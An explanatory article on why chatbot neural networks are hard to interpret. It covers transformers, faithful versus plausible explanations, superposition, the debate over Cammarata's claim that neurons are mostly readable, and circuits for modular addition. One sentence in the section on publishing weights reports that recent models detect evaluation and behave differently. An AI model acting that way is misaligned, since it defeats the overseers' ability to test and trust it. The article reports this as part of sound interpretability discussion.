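# The black-box problem in conversational AI: why neural networks are hard to read and how far their replies can be explained

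## What a black box is, and how a chatbot computes a reply

A black box is a system in which people can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Most conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are now black boxes. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs the user's text through a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of stored numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusted those numbers repeatedly until the network became good at predicting text. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) calls a system opaque when neither users nor developers have a reliable method of seeing how it gets from a particular prompt to a particular output. A chatbot's developers can therefore describe exactly how it calculates and still be unable to tell a user why it gave a certain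 answer.

### From written rules to trained numbers

Early chatbots did not have the black-box problem. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what the user typed. It looked for a keyword, split the sentence using a template for that keyword, and put the pieces back together around a stock phrase. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) gives the example of a rule that turns any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X", whatever X means.

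Weizenbaum printed the complete list of keywords and rules at the end of the paper, so a reader can work out a reply by hand. Suppose a user types "I am tired". The program swaps "I am" for "you are", finds the template for sentences that contain "you are", and takes the next of the four replies listed under it. The first time this template matches, the user sees "Is it because you are tired that you came to me", and the second time "How long have you been tired". If the user had typed "unhappy" instead of "tired", a template higher on the list would have matched first, and its first reply is "I am sorry to hear you are unhappy". A reader can trace every part of a reply to a line that someone wrote, and the largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held only about 50 keywords.

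Weizenbaum expected this sort of explanation to stop the program from seeming magical and show it to be "a mere collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible". Some people who conversed with ELIZA were still very hard to convince that it was not human. It was a black box to them, although anyone who read the script could see how it worked.

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, dropped most hand-written rules and trained a neural network on helpdesk chats and film subtitles to predict the next part of a conversation from what came before. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which also learn by predicting text but use far more of it, much of it from the internet.

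This loss of transparency was already visible in 2015. Vinyals and Le's network said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" A programmer who found such a contradiction in ELIZA would look up the two rules and correct one of them. Vinyals and Le had no rules to look up, and they attributed the inconsistency in general terms to the simplicity of the model and its training data.

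### One prompt through a transformer

Modern language models share a network design called the transformer, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes stage by stage. Suppose a user asks, "In baseball, what does the bat hit?", and the chatbot has so far written only "The". The chatbot's software joins the question and the unfinished reply into one text, with markers that show who wrote each part. The network's only task is then to give a probability to every possible continuation.

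**Tokens.** The software first cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token. Rarer words are split into pieces that may not mean anything. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a widely used tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the identification numbers 359, 71 and 66291. After this step, the network handles only numbers.

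**Embeddings.** Each identification number selects a vector, a list of numbers that typically has thousands of entries in large models. Training also determines these numbers. Keller and Eisenmann suggest thinking of the vector as a record of what the token might mean. The vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the sporting and the animal meaning.

An attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how well that token matches itself and every earlier one, converts the matches into shares that add up to one, and collects information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. If "baseball" receives a large share at "bat", the information from that word can strengthen the sporting sense of "bat" and weaken the animal one. A chatbot's attention layers don't use later tokens, so if "baseball" had come at the end of the question, it could not have affected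 the vector at "bat", although the vectors at later positions could still have combined the two words.

**Neurons.** A feed-forward layer of neurons comes next and works on each token's vector separately. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs of 0.5 and −1 and weights of 2 and 0.3, the sum is 1 − 0.3, so the activation is 0.7. If the first weight were −2, the sum would be −1.3 and the activation would be zero. In a real chatbot, each neuron has thousands of inputs and each layer has thousands of neurons. Another set of weights converts the neurons' activations back into a vector of the original length.

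**The running sum.** Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the layer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, often dozens of times, and each layer reads from the sum and adds to it, so a late layer can use what an early layer added. By the end, the vector at "The" combines contributions from the token itself and from all the layers, mixed together in the same few thousand numbers.

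**Scores and softmax.** After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by another set of weights to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but for one with only three, scored 2, 1 and 0, the calculation would run as follows.

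| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 2 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67 |
| baseball | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 / 11.11 ≈ 0.24 |
| pitcher | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 11.11 ≈ 0.09 |

**Sampling.** The network outputs probabilities, and ordinary software uses them to pick the token. The software can always take the most probable token, the "greedy" method that Vinyals and Le used. Chatbots more often sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so "ball" would come up about two-thirds of the time. Before the softmax, all the scores are divided by a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and one above 1 makes it less likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores above become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "ball" rises to about 0.87.

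**Repetition.** The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. Since every token becomes part of the input for those after it, one unlikely draw can change the rest of the answer. If the software had drawn "pitcher", the network would have had to continue a sentence that begins "The pitcher", perhaps with a remark about who throws the ball. For this reason alone, two users who ask the same question may get different answers.

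A chatbot computes its replies using two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Weights stay fixed while the chatbot answers and are the same for every user of the same model, but activations are computed anew for each text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, large language models can have billions or even trillions of weights (the article calls them parameters), and researchers can read all of them and record every activation. They cannot turn this data into an explanation or use it to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. The term "black box" is a little misleading, because a developer can look at anything inside the model.

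### What publishing the weights would change

If developers can see every number and outsiders cannot, publication might look like the obvious remedy. Whether it helps depends on where the opacity comes from. *Data over dialogue* is one of several papers that rely here on an analysis by Jenna Burrell from 2016. As *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises it, opacity has at least three sources:

- Secrecy: developers keep parts of the system to themselves, such as the training data or the training algorithm.
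- Lack of technical training: a user does not have the knowledge to make sense of the system's inner workings.
- Mismatch with human reasoning: machine learning optimises a very large number of quantities at once, whereas people reason in a few steps about things they can name.

In some cases, secrecy is the only obstacle to understanding a system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check the tool's method because it was a trade secret. The court still allowed its use, but required written warnings and ruled that the score must not determine a sentence. Rost thinks any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool's method if the company gave access to it.

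A language model remains hard to understand even when its developer publishes the weights, as some do. Publication ends the secrecy about the network itself, though the training data may remain secret. A user without technical training can then open a file of several billion numbers but understands the chatbot no better than before. An expert can run the model and experiment on it, but will not find the reasons for a reply written anywhere in the file. Wood and Rebera point out that even a person fully competent to understand a machine may fail because there are too many weights and connections to examine. Reading a billion weights at one per second, day and night, would take almost 32 years. Developers may also retrain a system within weeks or months, so a review can be out of date before it is complete.

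More reviewers would solve the problem of time but not the mismatch. A weight of 0.3 in the neuron above has no meaning by itself. Its effect depends on the inputs, the other weights and what later layers do with the result. There is also evidence of a further complication, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Rost also concludes that full access to weights and training logs does not make the most capable models transparent, partly for a different reason, which is that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. In the larger argument, Rost compares six governance arrangements using a single analyst's ratings and presents the resulting patterns as hypotheses, but the point about weights does not depend on those ratings.

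It is less clear whether the mismatch is permanent. Wood and Rebera hold that practically all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. However, their reasons for opacity in principle include mathematics that nobody knows yet but someone could discover. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more hopeful and argues that systems that can explain themselves would help with both the lack of technical training and the mismatch, but that secrecy can be hard to remove and people sometimes want to keep it. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out what happens inside a trained network, assume that at least part of the mismatch can be overcome. Besides reading the network's numbers, they change weights or activations and observe what happens to the output, which lets them test a proposed explanation.

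### What counts as an explanation

The simplest way to get an explanation from a chatbot is to ask for one. If a chatbot has answered that the bat hits the ball and a user asks why, it might reply that in baseball the pitcher throws a ball and the batter tries to strike it. This explanation is true and gives a good reason for the answer. But the chatbot generated it token by token, as it did the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the calculation that ranked "ball" above "baseball".

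Researchers therefore distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a system with an extra component that has learned to write explanations from examples. This component may become very good at writing convincing explanations, but its training doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. An ELIZA reply is easy to explain faithfully by naming the keyword, the template and the position in the list of replies, though people might prefer an explanation that is more flattering to the program.

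An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be worse than none. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that such an explanation could be the worst kind when it has legal consequences, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a doctor who accepts a convincing but false explanation of a system's recommendation and chooses the wrong treatment. The second paper also argues that research on language models has paid too much attention to plausibility. One likely reason is that plausibility is easier to measure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions HateExplain, a benchmark in which people highlight the words that justify their judgement of a text. Researchers can then count how often a model's explanation picks out the same words. A high count shows that the explanation resembles a human one, but the model may have reached its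 verdict another way. The survey also describes a more demanding test of whether people who have read a model's explanation can predict what the model will do in other cases.

The question "why did it say that?" can mean at least three things, and even a faithful explanation has to answer a particular one. The user may want to know which training caused the habit, which internal steps produced this reply, or which parts of the prompt mattered. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that separate groups of methods have developed for the training data, the network's components and the input, and that all of them have the same mathematical form. Each method takes one output and scores every candidate cause, such as training examples, neurons or words of the prompt.

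The three answers share a form but are not interchangeable. In the baseball example, an answer about training would point to texts in which bats hit balls. An answer about internal steps would have to show, among other things, whether information moved from "baseball" to "bat", and which layers then raised the score of "ball". To test the effect of the prompt, one could delete the words "In baseball" and see whether the probability of "ball" falls. If it does, the words mattered, but the test does not show what the network did with them or where it learned the association. For ELIZA, the three answers are nearly the same, because the program executes the line Weizenbaum wrote, and that line specifies the words that trigger it. For a language model, researchers have to find each answer separately, and none of them accounts for the random draw at the end, which may be the only reason one user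 read "ball" and another "baseball".

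## How networks store concepts in neurons

The most direct way to read a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. A researcher runs many texts or images through the network, collects the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. If they are all texts about baseball, the researcher labels the neuron "baseball". If every neuron had a reliable label, a person could read the activations behind a chatbot's reply as a list of concepts.

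By the early 2020s, much of the field had given up on reading neurons. Many neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated things, and the theory of superposition gave a reason to expect this in any network with more concepts than neurons. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped build this case against reading neurons. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, argues that the case was mostly wrong. Other researchers have since begun to test his claims.

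### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes this neuron and calls such neurons polysemantic.

Researchers can't give a polysemantic neuron a single label. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, they can't tell from its high activation alone which one the network has detected, and the neuron's outgoing weights pass on the signal for both. The activations of other neurons may resolve the ambiguity, but researchers then have to interpret groups of neurons, and there are vastly more possible groups than neurons.

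*Zoom In* also described what looked like a network creating such a mixture. A neuron that detected cars fed into a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. As Cammarata recounts, the Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) graded the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

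### Labelling neurons automatically

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to examine by hand. In 2023 an OpenAI team that included Cammarata tried to label them all using GPT-4, which was then the company's most capable model. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure with three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives short texts, together with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a brief explanation such as "words about baseball".
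2. GPT-4 receives other texts and the explanation, but not the activations, and estimates what the activation will be at each token.
3. Ordinary software compares the estimates with the real activations. The score is 1 if they match perfectly and around 0 if the explanation is no help.

Suppose the explanation is "words about baseball" and one of the new texts describes a bat flying out of a cave. GPT-4 would estimate zero activation at "bat". If the real activation is high, the score falls, and the researchers learn that the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

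About 1.7% of the neurons, or some 5,200, had explanations that scored above 0.7. Cammarata calls this the team's most generous measure. A neuron's explanation may score low because the neuron does several unrelated things, because it does one thing that GPT-4 failed to recognise, or because GPT-4 found the right explanation but then estimated the activations badly. The share of neurons with a simple meaning could therefore be higher than the 1.7% that this procedure could explain.

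### The toy model of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, offered a reason why neurons might be polysemantic. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow space and then restore it. A feature here is just a number that shows how strongly something is present, with 0 for absent. If there are n features and the narrow space has m dimensions, with m smaller than n, the network calculates

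output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The features are a list of n numbers, x. The matrix W turns x into m numbers, and Wᵀ, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, turns them back into n numbers. The network then adds b, a list of constants, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the output as close to x as possible.

The network could give m of the features a dimension each and drop the rest, or it can keep more than m by letting them overlap. Each feature has a direction in the narrow space, which can be pictured as an arrow. When two arrows have length 1, the interference between their features equals the cosine of the angle between them, so features at right angles don't interfere.

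A network can represent three features, A, B and C, as arrows in two dimensions. All three arrows can be at right angles to each other only if one has zero length, which drops that feature. The network can instead point the arrows 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each feature that is present subtracts 0.5 from each of the others. With b set to zero, the calculation gives the following results.

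| Features present | Input x | WᵀWx | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only A is present, the ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers the input exactly. When A and B are both present, each comes back at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out.

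Whether the overlap is worth having depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. If the network stores only A and B and drops C, the squared error is 1 whenever C is present, so the average error is p. If it stores all three at 120 degrees, the squared error is 0.5 when exactly two are present and 3 when all three are, so the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

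| Probability that a feature is present | Average error if C is dropped | Average error if all three overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Overlap slightly increases the error when each feature is present half the time, but reduces it by a factor of more than 60 when each is present 1% of the time. Most features a language model has to represent are rarely present, which researchers call being sparse. Few sentences mention baseball, and hardly any mention both baseball and Bengali grammar, so an overlap between these two features will seldom cause errors.

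Networks can pack features more tightly than this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of five concepts on two neurons, where a network that receives "dog" and "heart" together might read them as "apple". If five arrows are spaced evenly, 72 degrees apart, even a single feature causes false readings of about 0.31 for its two neighbours. These are positive, so the ReLU doesn't remove them. Setting each of the constants in b to −0.31 removes them but also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69, which the network can correct with larger weights.

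Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, as the three-feature example shows when its two dimensions are treated as two neurons. If A points along the first neuron, that neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. The second neuron's activation is 0 for A, about 0.87 for B and about −0.87 for C, so neither neuron stands for one feature. Turning all three arrows by the same angle leaves the output unchanged but gives each neuron a different mixture of features. Which features share a neuron would then be an accident, and studying the neuron would reveal little about how the network organises its concepts. This is why many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

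The toy model shows that superposition can help a network, but not how much superposition real networks contain. Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't show this either, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Two features in two dimensions can have arrows at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap and the network can recover both perfectly.

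### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata went back to the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, looked for a single feature they might share, and proposed a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Nobody would have predicted these extra cases from the label "cats and cars". On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

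Cammarata also withdrew the interpretation of the car and dog neurons. If the network had stored the car in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron would have to respond to that combination, and he says none does. He now regards the connection as ordinary generalisation. The circuit was the only one of its kind in *Zoom In*, and he knows of no other published example.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then extends to related things. His example is a neuron in a language model that began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated functions, but following it through training would show how one led to the other.

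The two theories disagree about what kinds of things share a neuron. Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and they may have nothing else in common, whereas under recursive generalization they share one because they are related. If superposition is right, a network with fewer neurons should mix more unrelated things in each one. If recursive generalization is right, each neuron should instead cover a broader category.

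In the original InceptionV1 network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He now judges 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron in the small versions might cover many kinds of car, whereas the large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers were still hard to interpret, but the least interpretable neurons he could find had come to cover related concepts.

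This is better evidence than the V shape because it compares many networks rather than reinterpreting one neuron. It still rests on judgements about what counts as interpretable, and Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) presents contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image network with an older design. It finds that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons are less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Both results can be correct if older designs produce messier neurons, as Cammarata believes. In that case, researchers have to check each design to find out whether its neurons are readable.

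Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical network uses something like it in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds, but not in the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Two of her reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers for each token to carry information between 48 layers, which contain 307,200 neurons in total. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need another method to read the residual stream.

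### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A neuron pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. A neuron with a ReLU has only a positive pole, because its activation is never negative. Qwen3-32B instead uses neurons that compute two weighted sums of their inputs. One sum, the gate, passes through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero. The neuron then multiplies the result by the other sum, which can be positive or negative. If the gate is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when the other sum is 2 and about −7.9 when it is −2. If the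 gate is −4, the activation is close to zero in both cases.

Each neuron also has a fixed vector, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions, and the texts that produce them may have little in common. If a neuron had positive activations for baseball and negative ones for cooking, it could be counted as one neuron that responds to two topics or as two poles, positive and negative, that respond to one topic each.

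The result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic, but also responds more weakly to stories about voyages in general, or to texts about steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor who looks only at strong activations would call this a Titanic neuron, while one who includes weak activations would need a longer description. "Strong" can mean the top few per cent of all activations, or those above some fraction of the neuron's maximum. For a neuron active on one token in 10,000, the top 1% would consist almost entirely of activations near zero.

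Auditors also have to decide what counts as "one job", since closely related idioms in two languages could be counted as one or two. The auditing software also makes mistakes. It reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron that often turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the software missed because it looked only at the text before each activation. Cammarata says that in the sets he has studied more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, counting strong activations, though the samples were small. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but included one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

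### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

OpenAI's team and Cammarata examined different models, counted different things and used different standards, so their two percentages don't show that researchers went from understanding almost no neurons in 2023 to understanding nearly all of them in 2026. A third figure helps to separate the effects of these differences. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, and reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

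| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | GPT-4's explanation predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
| Share that met it | About 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL's weights did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from changes in the tools and the standard. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the rise. Better tools probably account for some of it, since the AI systems available in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, but the new standard is also easier to meet. A neuron may respond mainly to baseball and still fail the 2023 test, because the label "baseball" doesn't predict which baseball words will produce an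 activation of 3 and which will produce an activation of 8.

The remaining difference, between 70% and 90%, could come from using a newer and larger model. It could also come partly from counting poles instead of whole neurons. GPT-2 XL's neurons can have large positive activations, but their negative activations never go below about −0.17, so only the positive pole matters much. If 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs could be unrelated. Nobody can tell from the published percentages how much of the improvement comes from the models, the tools or the definitions.

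### Can the descriptions predict anything?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he thinks Cammarata defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

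The items on almost any list have something in common if an observer can choose the description afterwards. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things, all of which are produced in Italy. The example is meant to show that a neuron may follow a rule that people overlook. It also shows how easily an observer could supply a rule that the network doesn't use. Researchers can test whether a neuron follows a proposed rule by using the rule to predict how the neuron will respond to new text.

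Goodfire did this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026). AI agents studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later model than the one in the essay, and wrote descriptions of them. A second model, given only the descriptions, could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a random passage is rarely about anything close to the neuron's subject.

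In another, harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had estimated from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. A description that merely fit past examples would be unlikely to pass these tests.

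Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the others, but some are "genuinely polysemantic", with more than one meaning. The results are strongest for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, and the descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker.

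The choice of text may also matter. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. People who want explanations of a chatbot's behaviour are often most interested in unusual prompts, where a description that works on ordinary text might fail.

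Some support for reading neurons comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of a Gospel. The neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both contexts, so it is less polysemantic than it first appears. An automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention that word.

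Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't replicate the 90% figure, because they counted individual cases rather than poles and judged neurons by their outputs. But it suggests that some neurons looked polysemantic because researchers had examined only what activates them. Shone and Dunlap also report, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

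### How many neurons matter at once

A list of labels is useful only if it is short enough to read. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders, so researchers who worked with neurons directly would not need a longer list of parts to explain a model's behaviour.

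Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by switching off weak activations. In this mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. Within the chosen experts, the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%.

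In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts on the forum LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026) then checked whether this holds for other models. The group took the same 2.9% as the largest acceptable rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In the four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose.

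| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends on what one includes. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. Once this expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The group hasn't run that check on the model Goodfire used.

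None of this tests whether neurons have one main job, since a neuron can be essential to a prediction and still be polysemantic. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim. Even if that study confirmed the claim, Nanda's other objection would remain. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, because a neuron that recognises pointed objects could play a quite different part in combination with another neuron. In the largest Gemma 3 model, some 286,000 neurons can take part in such combinations each time the model chooses a token.

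## Why readable parts do not add up to an explanation

Even if every neuron in a chatbot had a reliable label, the labels wouldn't show how the active concepts combined to produce a word. To find that out, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable step. They have worked out almost the whole calculation in a few very small networks.

### A network that adds on a circle

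In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it got nearly all the other pairs right. It had learned a general method, which the researchers worked out from its weights and activations.

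The network places the numbers around a circle. For a step size k, the number a sits at an angle of a × k × 360/113 degrees, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, the attention and feed-forward layers combine them using the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The last set of weights then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. For the correct answer, the angle is zero, so the score is 1.

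A single circle places some wrong answers very close to the correct one. With a step size of 14, an answer that is 8 too high lands 112 positions further round a circle of 113, one position short of the correct answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles. The table counts all five equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step size | Score of the correct answer | Score of an answer 8 too high |
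|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Researchers could not have discovered this method from neuron labels alone. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula that involves only one of the five step sizes. A researcher could correctly label 44 of them "varies with step size 14" and still not know that the network performs addition. Explaining the method also requires the weights that connect the neurons to the answers, and the trigonometry needed to understand what those weights do.

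Nanda and colleagues tested their account by replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with values from the formulas. The network's accuracy didn't change, and its loss rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five step sizes from the output greatly increased the loss, whereas removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Few explanations of a neural network are this complete, and Nanda and colleagues say theirs took a lot of manual work. GPT-2 XL has 600 times as many neurons as this network and does far more than one task.

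Researchers also need the right mathematics. When they applied the same analysis to networks that multiply, the networks seemed to use every step size at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how the researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3² and 6 equal to 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, multiplication becomes addition and the network's neurons fall into clear groups. The network already had this structure, but the researchers couldn't see it with the numbers in their original order.

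### Different methods for the same task

An explanation of one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention added angles, a method they call the Clock. Another, whose attention they fixed to weight every token equally, learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

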